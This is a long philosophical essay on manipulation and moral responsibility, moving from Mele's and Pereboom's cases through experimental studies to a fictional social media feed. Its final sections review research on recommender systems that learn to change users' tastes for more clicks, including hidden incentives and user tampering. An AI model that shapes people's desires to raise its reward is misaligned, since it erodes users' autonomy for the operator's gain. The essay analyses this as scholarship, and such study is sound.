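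Disclosure affects the fox differently. If we persuade him that he calls the grapes sour only because he cannot reach them, he may start wanting them again and be as frustrated as he was at first. He would also need a ladder to reach them. The cinema audience needs no new options, because ice cream was on sale all along and the adverts only created a desire for it.

If an influence depends on ignorance, requiring disclosure works much like banning it, because a cinema would have no reason to pay for adverts that stopped working once it announced them. If the adverts kept working, the cinema could print a warning on every ticket, sell just as much ice cream and answer complaints by pointing to the warning.

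## Ann and Beth: whether deliberate shaping changes who is responsible

The ice-cream adverts produced a single craving, which a customer could disown once she learned about the adverts. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines someone replacing most of what a person cares about. Ann made herself into a driven philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has thought carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. He also secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Afterwards Beth is as devoted to philosophy as Ann.

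The brainwashers need not have damaged Beth's ability to reflect. Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that they can make the new values so central that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom questions them. If Beth asks herself whether she works too much, she will answer as Ann would. Unlike the obedient wife, Beth already had her own standards, which the dean took away.

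Beth's case raises three questions: whether she is responsible for acting on her new values, how much to blame the dean, and whether her new wants should count in judging what is good for her. Answering one does not settle the others.

### Does it matter how Beth came to be this way?

Harry Frankfurt thought that deliberate shaping does not change who is responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what they do if they want to do it, are wholeheartedly behind that want, and the want fits reasonably well with the rest of their mind. He compares two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One is glad to have the craving and the other hates it, so only the first makes the craving his own. Frankfurt wrote of the causes of such attitudes that "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele, 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). By this standard, Beth is as responsible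 as Ann.

Beth's endorsement of her love of philosophy may lack authority, since she approves of it only because of what the brainwashers did. If a further endorsement had to supply that authority, it would need another to support it, and so on forever. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, avoids this regress by looking at how Beth treats other people. In another version of Mele's story that he discusses, the manipulators give Beth the values of the murderer Charles Manson. Suppose she then maliciously injures you. Talbert follows P. F. Strawson in treating blame as a response to the ill will or indifference that people show us. Beth knows she is hurting you and doesn't see that as a reason to stop. Talbert thinks you can reasonably blame her because she has shown you ill will, wherever it came from.

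Mele disagrees. He thinks two people could have the same thoughts, wants and abilities and still differ in responsibility because of how they came to have them. But the excuse he defends covers only a person whose values had for years ruled out even wanting to do a certain kind of thing, and who was responsible for having those values. The excuse also requires that manipulators suddenly reversed those values without her consent, leaving her either unable to bring herself to act differently or able to do so only because of values they gave her.

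An exceptionally kind woman who becomes a killer overnight has this excuse. Beth probably does not, because she must sometimes have wanted to stay late at the office even before the dean interfered. Someone whose values another person changed gradually over several years does not have it either. Mele says only that his conditions are enough to excuse a person, so he allows for other excuses.

Mele also accepts that some implanted attitudes make little difference to responsibility. In one example, Phil has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit for this. The likely reason is that Phil would have helped without the implanted belief, whereas the kind woman would never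 have killed if she had not been manipulated.

John Christman tries to take account of a want's history by asking what the person herself would think of that history. In his original version, a want is autonomous if she approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, as long as her approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. His revised test is whether she would feel alienated from the want if she reflected on it knowing how it arose. Colburn's independence condition depends instead on whether the influence would still explain the want if she knew about it.

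Christman's revised test gives a sensible answer about the cinema customer who disowns her craving. It works less well for Beth because, as Weimer objects, her present mind determines how she would respond. She might deplore the dean's methods and still be grateful for the results. To get a different answer we would have to ask the old Beth, and then the answer would depend on her past after all.

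Talbert argues persuasively that someone Beth injures does not need to study Beth's past before resenting her. He is less persuasive about punishment, which seems to require that Beth had a fair chance to avoid becoming dangerous. If she had worked for years to become kind, it is hard to say what more she should have done to protect herself from the brainwashers.

### Pereboom's four cases

Mele's position depends on a difference between what manipulators do to Beth and what genes, parents and chance do to everyone. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that no such difference matters. He tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills a man named White for his own advantage:

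1. Neuroscientists directly control Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody has interfered with him, but the world is deterministic, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

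In all four stories, Plum endorses the wants he acts on and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first story. Since he finds no relevant difference between any story and the next, he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last one either. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did every time. Pereboom's target is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even in a deterministic world.

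This argument does not shift the blame from Beth to the dean. If the world is deterministic, causes beyond the dean's control also determined his decision to hire the brainwashers, so the argument excuses him too.

Michael McKenna accepts that Plum is responsible in all four stories, which he calls a hard-line reply. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), he recognises that it is attractive to judge the manipulated Plum not responsible, but thinks we should resist that judgement. He reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with an ordinary person in a deterministic world. It is at least an open question whether that person is responsible, so if there is no relevant difference between the stories, it is also an open question whether Plum is responsible when neuroscientists control him. This is consistent, but hard to accept if the neuroscientists have arranged the decision we are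 blaming him for.

Philosophers who give soft-line replies look for a difference between the stories. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, focuses on the first. If the neuroscientists produce all of Plum's thoughts from moment to moment, he may not be acting at all, which would make his case unlike an ordinary one. If they leave him enough of his own reasoning to count as acting, it is less clear that we should excuse him. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) also argues that Plum does not act intentionally in the first story. In a later version, Pereboom has the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which leaves more of the reasoning to him.

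Another possible difference is that only some of the stories have a manipulator. Information Philosopher describes the Default Responsibility Principle, proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which holds that you are responsible for being in a certain state if nobody else is. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the objection that natural forces could do the same thing as a manipulator. Suppose lightning strikes Beth and leaves her with Manson's values. Nobody else is responsible, but she seems to have as good an excuse as if the dean had done it.

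The lightning case suggests that Beth's excuse does not depend on anyone's intention. A better explanation is that she is excused because something bypassed her ability to assess her values and decide whether to keep them, as either lightning or a dean could. Ordinary upbringing usually leaves people with some of this ability and often helps them develop it. This ability seems the best place to look for a difference between the stories, though the training in Pereboom's third story may leave Plum with very little of it.

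### Does a planner's intention change people's judgements?

Psychologists have tested whether people blame someone less for an act that another person planned. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) asked American adults online to read about a government that destroys its country's food supplies. Hungry workers then raid a village and kill innocent people. In the first study, some of the 78 participants read that the government had planned the shortage to cause the raid, and the others read that the shortage was an accident. The story gave no sign that the workers knew of any plan. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers varied), and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

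A second study, with 334 participants, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Participants blamed the workers less for attacking the village the government intended them to attack than for attacking another one, but the difference was only 0.22 standard deviations.

Later studies looked for the reason blame fell. When the government had planned the attack, participants agreed more strongly that it made the workers attack, and this statistically accounted for much of the reduction in blame. The last study, with 300 participants and four stories, also asked some of them whether the situation itself, such as the lack of food, had caused the wrongdoing. Their answers did not depend on whether anybody had planned the wrongdoing. Participants seem to have thought that a planner had more control over the people in the situation, although the pressure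 on them was the same.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated the planner's intention from the method in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over his table, which kills a man. Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

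It made no significant difference whether the tourist foresaw that he would make the businessman jump. If the tourist intended this, the businessman's rating fell from 4.93 to 4.53, or about 0.2 standard deviations. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his rating fell from 5.44 to 4.87, or about 0.35 standard deviations, if the tourist also intended the death.

The tourist's method mattered much more. In one version, he drops a nut that splashes hot coffee, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded. In another, he drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill. The tourist plans Cedric's death in both versions, but the businessman's rating was 5.42 with the nut and 3.63 with the pill, a difference of more than one standard deviation. When the businessman meant to kill, his average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only if the tourist had bypassed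 his normal reasoning.

Participants also held the tourist somewhat less responsible when the businessman intended the death, even though the businessman could not have influenced the tourist's decision. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people judge responsibility by how firmly an outcome depends on each person. Someone determined to kill Cedric would probably have tried again if the first attempt had failed, so the death depends more on that person and less on anyone else. The modest effect of the government's plan in the earlier experiments may therefore have little to do with manipulation in particular.

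In more recent experiments, reported in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) also found a large effect when manipulators replace someone's values. They used a version of Mele's story about Sally, a kind woman who commits murder after psychologists give her cruel values. In one experiment, 58 per cent of participants denied that she was morally responsible, compared with 2.9 per cent when nobody had manipulated her. Participants seem to have excused her because they thought she had less free will, not because they thought she had become a different person. But only the manipulated Sally had earlier worked to become good, and some participants may have given her credit for that.

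These findings matter to Pereboom's argument because its first step relies on our reaction to the manipulated Plum. Murray and Lombrozo argue that people fully excuse a manipulated person only when the manipulator bypasses her reasoning, and determinism need not bypass anyone's reasoning. They also report a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, who tested Pereboom's four stories and found that people judged Plum differently in each. On average, participants denied that Plum was responsible only when somebody directly and intentionally manipulated him.

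Pereboom could reply that people hold the ordinary Plum responsible because they overlook the causes of his behaviour, and that the neuroscientists make those causes easier to see. More surveys would not settle this, because they can show which features of a case affect people's judgements but not whether those features should. If the hungry workers were under the same pressure either way, anyone who wants to excuse them because of a plan they knew nothing about has to explain why the plan matters. The findings are a better guide to how jurors might react to entrapment, for example, than to what they ought to decide. Even as a guide to reactions they are limited, because participants judged short stories about violence rather than gradual changes in someone's tastes.

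### Blaming the planner as well

We can blame the dean without excusing Beth. In the version of the coffee story with the nut, participants gave the tourist 5.90 and the businessman 5.42, so they held both largely responsible. Phillips and Shaw also found evidence against the idea that people treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up, so that blaming the planner more leaves less for everyone else. In the second study, participants blamed the workers more for attacking one village than the other, but blamed the government almost equally in both cases.

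The planner's intention affected blame for the planner more than blame for the people manipulated. In the first study, planning the shortage raised blame for the government by 1.12 standard deviations, almost twice as much as it reduced blame for the workers. But participants still blamed a government that caused the shortage by accident, presumably because it should have been more careful with the nation's food.

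The dean did wrong by changing Beth's values, even if she never harms anyone. If she kills someone because he gave her Manson's values, whether he is also responsible for the death depends on what he intended or should have foreseen. The women at the second kiln have done nothing that needs an excuse, so asking how responsible they are doesn't tell us how much to blame the owner.

### Should Beth's new wants count?

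Suppose the dean offers Beth a post with more research and less free time. The old Beth would have hated it, but the new Beth is delighted. If we judge her welfare only by what she wants now, the dean hasn't harmed her, and may even have helped her by giving her wants that her job can satisfy. But if we ignore her new wants because of where they came from, we could lock her out of her office for her own good and make her miserable.

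We can avoid both results by asking what we are concluding from the want. Beth's love of philosophy is a good reason to let her do philosophy now, as with Amy and her tennis. But it is poor evidence that the dean made her life better, because he also gave her the standard she judges by. The views she had reached through years of reflection before he interfered are better evidence.

The status of Beth's new wants could also change over time. In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele treats a want as compelled if it arose by bypassing a person's control over her own mind and she is now practically unable to get rid of it. If Beth later became able to give up her devotion to philosophy and chose to keep it, it would no longer be compelled in this sense. Weimer's stricter standard requires a person to have had control over how a want developed as well as whether she keeps it. That may be the right standard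 for autonomy, but it seems too strict for welfare. If Beth spent ten happy years as a philosopher, knowing what the dean had done and able to stop, it would be odd to say that philosophy was not part of what was good for her.

A freely chosen want can also stop counting towards a person's welfare. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she cannot get rid of the craving. Although she chose it freely, she now judges that satisfying it does her no good. To assess someone's welfare, we therefore need to know both how she acquired a want and whether she can still revise it.

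None of this would justify secretly brainwashing Beth again to restore her old values, because that would override her judgement just as the dean did. It would be better to tell her what happened and give her a long leave to see her old friends and take up her old interests. She may find that she prefers that life, but if she would still rather go back to her desk, we should let her.

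## The advertising algorithm: whether manipulation needs an intention

The dean who changed Beth's values planned the change and hired people to carry it out, whereas *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes a change of wants that nobody planned. One evening Alice logs in to Sharely, an imaginary social media site, and scrolls past many photos of her friends at parties and clubs. She starts to feel dissatisfied with spending her evenings at home. Then Sharely shows her an advert for concert tickets. She follows the link, finds a band she vaguely likes and, after checking that her friend Brandon is free, buys two tickets.

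A neural network, which is software that adjusts itself in response to feedback, chose the photos and the advert. Sharely's owner, Telos, trained it to increase the time people spend on the site and how often they click on adverts, because both make money. The network learned from similar users' behaviour that people like Alice often click on adverts for nights out after seeing their friends on nights out, especially in the evening. Nobody at Telos had the idea of showing her the photos and then the advert. Real sites are more complicated, as Graff says, because they tend to choose posts and adverts with separate systems and probably combine the networks' predictions with rules set by people. But these predictions still play a large part in what users see.

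### Looking for somebody who meant it

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. For example, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle uses the influencer's own ideals as the standard, so Mike, who guilt-trips Janice into cancelling her holiday, manipulates her if he is trying to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should. Noggle's 2025 book, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extends the idea to pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement.

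In 2003 Marcia Baron described manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is interfering too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. For Baron, manipulation involves intending to get someone to act, with too little concern for that person's ability to decide for herself. The intention may be unconscious, so a man who sulks until his wife gives in can manipulate her without realising it.

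Graff uses the example of Brandon to show why manipulation seems to require an intention. Suppose Alice feels miserable after looking at the party photos, and instead of an advert she gets a message from Brandon inviting her to the concert. She may decide just as badly as she would have after seeing the advert. But Brandon did not know how she felt, so he did not manipulate her.

If manipulation requires an intention, somebody or something at Telos must have had one. Graff looks for it in the company, its employees and the network, but is not satisfied with any of them.

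Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and most who accept company intentions reduce them to those of the company's members. We could ascribe an intention to Telos whenever that best explains what it does, but companies carefully control their public statements, so these are poor evidence of what they intend. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen cite Google's advice to app makers to consider several ways of making money if they want to maximise revenue. Graff replies that this advice contains nothing about what kind of influence the apps should use.

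Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said in 2017 that its designers had asked how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". But Klenk considers the connection between that aim and the effect on any one user tenuous. Parker's remark is good evidence of an intention to capture attention, but much weaker evidence that anyone intended to make people envy their friends.

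Looking at individual employees may not help, because a company can do things that none of them intended. One person at Telos might know that party photos make users feel left out, another might sell adverts to concert promoters, and a third might run the training. The harm could then be foreseeable to the company as a whole but not to any one of them, and each could honestly deny having intended it.

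The intention might instead belong to the network itself. Computer scientists have proposed technical definitions of intent for such systems, but Graff thinks that critics of social media should not rest their case on such a disputed idea. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists indirect ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeability is a substitute for intention, since people can foresee an effect without aiming at it.

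Graff's search shows that an intention may be missing or hard to prove, but a company may still have one. Suppose an analyst at Telos notices the pattern and writes a memo about it, and her managers decide to keep the pattern because it sells tickets. From then on, somebody wants users like Alice to feel left out. On Noggle's or Baron's account, that decision could make the feed a means of manipulation, although it would look the same to Alice as before. These accounts would also give a company a reason not to let its analysts investigate.

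Work published since 2025 has not settled whether manipulation requires an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo still defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Shlomo Cohen denies that any single feature is necessary, and treats intention as one of several features that make an influence more like a typical case of manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition, but thinks an approximate one would be enough for a legal right against manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which leaves open whether a training objective counts as a goal.

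### Mud on the path

We could judge whether something is manipulation by the influence alone, without looking for an intention. Anne Barnhill keeps Noggle's ideals but drops his requirement that somebody be trying to make a person violate them. For her, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals, in ways that are typically not in that person's interest. Allen Wood also looks at the influence rather than the influencer's mind. He wants "manipulation" to refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then give us reasons to condemn it. On either account, the feed manipulates Alice if it makes her more envious than her life warrants and she spends money as a result.

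But suppose a walker mistakes a streak of dried mud for a crack in the ground and panics. The mud has given her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, neither of which does her any good, but we would not say that it manipulated her. Adding that only people can manipulate would rule out the mud, but it would also rule out the feed, and it would still include some cases that are not manipulation. In an example from *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees someone who looks very much like his former partner and is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger is a person and has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his judgement, but has not manipulated him.

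In 2022, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson proposed the explanatory condition, which deals with such cases without bringing back intention. When *X* (a person, animal, institution or machine) influences a person *Y* by behaving in a certain way or having a certain feature, this is manipulation only if *X* has that behavior or feature partly because it tends to have that influence on *Y* or others like *Y*. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Pepp and her colleagues combine it with the requirement that the influence tends to bypass people's rational decision-making.

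The mud does not meet the condition, because it is on the path due to rain and boots and would be there even if it had never frightened anyone. If a landowner painted cracks on the path to keep walkers away, the cracks would meet the condition, because their tendency to frighten people would explain why they were there. The stranger at dinner does not meet it either, because the effect on people like Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way.

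The fox's vine also fails, because putting foxes off grapes does not explain its height. But the sweetness of the grapes meets the condition. Plants with sweet fruit spread their seeds when animals eat it, so grapes are sweet partly because sweetness makes animals want them. The condition therefore leaves open that the grapes manipulated the fox into wanting them in the first place. The other requirement rules this out, because sweetness is a reason to want a grape and does not bypass the fox's judgement.

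Alice's feed meets the condition. The network puts party photos before concert adverts because that sequence has tended to make people like her click. Pepp and her colleagues give a similar example, in which an engineer at Instagram trains a network to find videos and adverts that will interest people. The network ends up showing American users far-right videos that call for insurrection, paired with adverts for guns. Some users like the videos and others are appalled, but both keep watching. The engineer didn't intend to manipulate anyone and expected the network to find things people were already interested in. Yet the network shows those videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would rationally have chosen to.

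To apply the condition, we have to say exactly which influence we mean. A network might show Alice the concert advert because it has detected that she already wants to go out, and people who want concerts click on it. In that case, nobody would have changed what she wants. Telos could test whether the party photos contribute by leaving them out for half the users like Alice, chosen at random. If those users clicked on the advert less often, the photos made a difference, though perhaps only by reminding people of something they enjoy. Showing that the photos worked through envy would take further evidence, such as whether people were still glad of their tickets the next morning.

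Pepp and her colleagues think their concept serves regulation better than one based on intention. Engineers often do not know what their networks will learn to do, so a regulator who looked only for intent could miss much of the manipulation that people experience. They hold that the network itself is the manipulator and that companies must take suitable precautions before releasing it. This seems right about what a regulator should look for, since people can test a feed without evidence of what anyone intended. But a network cannot be fined or feel ashamed, so calling it the manipulator leaves open who is to blame. The duty to take precautions needs its own justification, and the obvious one is that companies should not expose people to serious, avoidable risks.

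### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Michael Klenk, who argued that manipulation need not be hidden, also thinks it doesn't require intention. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal by a means not chosen to reveal reasons to the person influenced. He interprets "aims" broadly, so that having a function is enough. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which explains its design even if nobody at the company quite intended it. YouTube's system for choosing the next video has the function of keeping people watching. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video is likely to hold their attention, regardless of whether they have any reason to watch it.

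The account covers cases that cause trouble for Noggle's. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who finds out that voters care about the environment. She wins by giving them good arguments for protecting it, though she does not care about it herself. The voters' beliefs are true and well supported, so she has not tried to make them fall short of any ideal. Klenk still thinks she has manipulated them, because her only reason for using good arguments was that they worked. He proposes asking whether she would have chosen another method if her arguments had not revealed reasons to the voters. An honest persuader would have, but the politician would have kept using the same arguments as long as they won votes.

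By this test, the feed manipulates Alice. The network would show her the party photos even if they gave her no reason to go to a concert, as long as she clicked. But the same holds for everything the network shows her. Suppose Alice is looking for a French course and Sharely shows her an advert for a good one near her home, with the price and the times. The network chose this advert because she was likely to click on it, so on Klenk's account it has manipulated her by telling her what she needed to know. Klenk acknowledges that his account must avoid classifying too many systems as manipulative, and he does not think that all manipulation is wrong. But if the concert advert and the French advert are both manipulation, we learn from the label how the network chooses adverts but very little about whether to trust the wants they produce.

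*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives a separate account of what it is to be manipulated, as opposed to manipulating. In *Othello*, Iago deceives Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Klenk argues that Othello's behaviour is manipulated because an injustice explains it, and that this would still be true if Iago were a robot. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would have been a tragedy but not manipulation. Klenk partly bases this on the philosopher David Enoch's view that adaptive preferences are troubling when an injustice explains them.

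This is a promising way to describe what happened to Alice without deciding what the network is, but it does not separate manipulation from adaptation. Both kiln owners in the earlier example unjustly refused to train women, and at both kilns that injustice explains why the women lost interest in skilled work, so on this account the women at both kilns were manipulated. The explanatory condition does distinguish the owners, at least at first, because only one of them refused to train women because of the effect this would have on what they wanted.

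### Judging the feed like a dangerous building

Graff thinks the explanatory condition is a step in the right direction, but he objects that people often cannot explain why a large network produced a particular output. He thinks Telos should not escape criticism just because its network is too complicated to understand.

The objection is a stronger reason not to rely on the condition to prove a case than to reject the condition itself. A gardener who saves the seeds of her largest pumpkins every year can explain why her pumpkins are large without knowing anything about their genes. Similarly, we know that training strengthened whatever raised the number of clicks, even if nobody can trace how the network picked out one photo. An experiment that withholds the party photos could show whether they helped raise that number. But some of what appears in any feed is due to chance, so it may be impossible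 to show why Alice saw those photos that evening.

Graff's alternative does not require such an explanation. On his view, online influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained, unless something more important justifies it. He compares this to negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos has also wronged them, even if we never learn whether they will get cancer or whether the asbestos caused it.

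He describes two ways a feed can put autonomy at risk. It can get people to act on bad reasons, such as false news or an irrational fear, or on good reasons that do not fit their plans. Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A concert is a good reason to go out, and one evening hardly matters. But if the network detects that she is easily influenced when she feels insecure, it will probably exploit this whenever she logs in, and her evenings will gradually stop reflecting anything she decided.

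Telos can predict that something like this will happen without any information about the French. Its network cannot tell which wants people would rather keep, and it can detect moods from clicks and cursor movements that a human salesman would never see. According to a leaked Facebook document that *The Australian* reported on in 2017, the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts. The evidence that such systems cause harm is less clear than the evidence that they have the opportunity to do so. Graff cites research linking social media use to lower self-esteem, but admits that the findings are mixed and that his examples are mostly illustrations.

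Nys and Engelen object that views like this assume people would decide autonomously if the site left them alone, when all sorts of accidents distort our decisions anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a feed that targets individual weaknesses adds to the ordinary risks. Whether it adds enough to be wrong depends on how much worse it makes people's decisions, which experiments would need to measure.

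Graff wants to identify what is wrong with the feed, and takes no position on whether it manipulates anyone. Barnhill has likewise argued that, for many practical purposes, identifying what is wrong with an influence matters more than deciding whether to label it "manipulation". *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) argues that the label is useful because it shows what very different influences have in common, so we do not have to judge each one from scratch. The label would also be useful if manipulation and adaptation called for different remedies.

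Extending Alice's case shows that they do. Graff suggests that if she keeps failing to study French, she may start to question whether she wants to learn it at all. Suppose she gives up on French because she no longer believes she will ever manage to learn it. That is an adaptive preference, much like the fox's, and the feed helped cause it. Her new taste for concerts is not adaptive, since it did not come from finding something else out of reach. On Graff's view the two changes are alike, because both reduce her control over her life, both were predictable in a general way, and Telos could have prevented both.

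The explanatory condition separates the two effects. The network shows party photos because they tend to make people want to go out. The photos also tend to make people give up French, but that is a side effect and doesn't explain why the network shows them. But if people who drop their hobbies spend more evenings on Sharely, the network may come to show more of whatever discourages hobbies, and then the loss of interest in French would also help explain the feed.

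If Alice's loss of interest is only a side effect, Telos could fix it by letting her switch Sharely off on the evenings she sets aside for French. Telos's revenue might fall slightly, but the network would have no tendency to undo the fix. Her taste for concerts is harder to fix. If Telos banned party photos before concert adverts but still trained the network on clicks, the network might learn to show holiday photos before adverts for flights, with the same success. Telos would have to change what it rewards. Graff's view gives Telos a reason to take both steps, but Telos needs something like the explanatory condition to tell when the smaller step, which leaves the reward unchanged, will not be enough.

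### Who answers for Alice's feed

On Noggle's and Baron's accounts, whoever had the intention is responsible for manipulating Alice. If the managers read the analyst's memo and kept the feed as it was, they are responsible. If there was no memo and nobody had the intention, then nobody manipulated Alice, though Telos may still have wronged her in some other way. The concert promoter who paid for the advert is probably not responsible in either case, since he only wanted to sell tickets to people who might like the band.

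Klenk's account can reach people who intended no harm. A manager who tells engineers to raise clicks by any legal means has chosen a way of influencing users without caring whether it shows them reasons, so she may be manipulating them herself. Responsibility may still be hard to divide. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, a survey of systems that produce text and images, Klenk (2025) notes that when people rely on such systems, it can become unclear how much responsibility falls on the developers, the companies that deploy the systems and the users.

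Pepp and her colleagues call the network the manipulator and hold the company to a duty of precaution. Graff holds the company directly responsible, as long as the risk was predictable and avoidable. In practice they differ little, since both would expect Telos to find out what its network does to people before releasing it. An easy first test would be to leave the party photos out for some users and compare what they did next with what other users did. If Telos never tried to find out, it could not excuse itself by saying that nobody there knew why the concert adverts were doing so well.

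## Simulated recommenders that change their users' tastes

Sharely's network might change what Alice wants because the change will bring more clicks later, or only as a side effect of getting clicks today. To illustrate the difference, suppose a site can show Leo either varied news or outrage, meaning posts that make him angry. He clicks on varied news with probability 0.5 whenever he sees it. He clicks on outrage with probability 0.4 the first time he sees it and 0.8 after that, because a single exposure gives him a taste for it.

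Suppose the site makes two recommendations. Recommending varied news twice yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks, recommending outrage twice yields 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and recommending one of each yields 0.9. A system that scores one recommendation at a time picks varied news both times, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, while a system that scores the total picks outrage both times.

Only the second system, which scores the total, acts because of the change in Leo's taste. If exposure had no effect on him, showing him outrage twice would earn 0.8, and this system would switch to varied news, while the system that scores one step at a time would carry on. This is close to the test the explanatory condition sets for Alice's feed.

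Scoring one step at a time does not guarantee that Leo's taste will stay the same. Suppose a company runs many short-sighted versions of its software and keeps whichever does best at bringing users back over a month. One version starts with outrage, perhaps because it was trying recommendations at random. Leo acquires the taste, and from then on even a short-sighted system recommends outrage, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. Over ten recommendations this version gets 7.6 clicks and the others get 5.0, so the company keeps and copies it. Nobody planned to change Leo, but the next generation starts with outrage because outrage changed the tastes of users like him. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that ordinary retraining and tuning could push real systems in this direction even if each version optimizes only short-term measures.

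### Having an incentive and acting on it

Computer scientists describe such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. In Leo's diagram, one path runs from the recommendation to his click, then to the reward. Another runs from the recommendation to his taste, his next click, and then the reward. Under the definition used in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a system has an incentive to influence Leo's taste when a path from its actions to its reward passes through his taste.

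Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, treat the path as necessary but not sufficient for user tampering. Pushing Leo's taste in some direction must also raise the system's expected reward. If one exposure raised his probability of clicking on outrage only to 0.5, the path would still exist, but using it would not increase that reward.

A system that would gain from changing its users may still not do so, either because it has too little data to learn that this would help or because its training settles on another strategy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and practice, and pursued if the learner does it. The incentive to change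 Leo is present for both systems, but it is not revealed to the first because that system is scored one step at a time.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* uses the word "intent" to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. It does not mean that software has a mind, or that designers are any less responsible for what they build. A system has intent in this sense if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and researchers have tried to make this precise in several ways:

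- For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to score better.
- Ashton, drawing on criminal law, says that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.
- Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This suggests changing the effect and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

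These definitions can give different results. Suppose a program has learned from millions of users that outrage followed by more outrage gets the most clicks, but it keeps no estimate of anyone's tastes. By Ashton's definition, it probably does not intend to change Leo's taste, since it neither observes the taste nor foresees a change in it. But it meets the test for intent based on Kenton's definition, because it would have learned to show varied news if tastes did not change.

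That test seems the most useful of the three for choosing a remedy because it doesn't require working out what the program represents internally, but it doesn't settle who is to blame.

### Simulations from 2020 to 2022

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 how competition between short-sighted learners can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more on the current move but lowered the reward for the next move by a full point. The researchers trained the learners to count only the present reward, so they should have defected, and with a standard training method they did.

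The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, as if future rewards counted. Q-learning, another common method, estimates the value of each action from experience. It sometimes failed even without competition between learners, and in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because its current move usually matched its previous one, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

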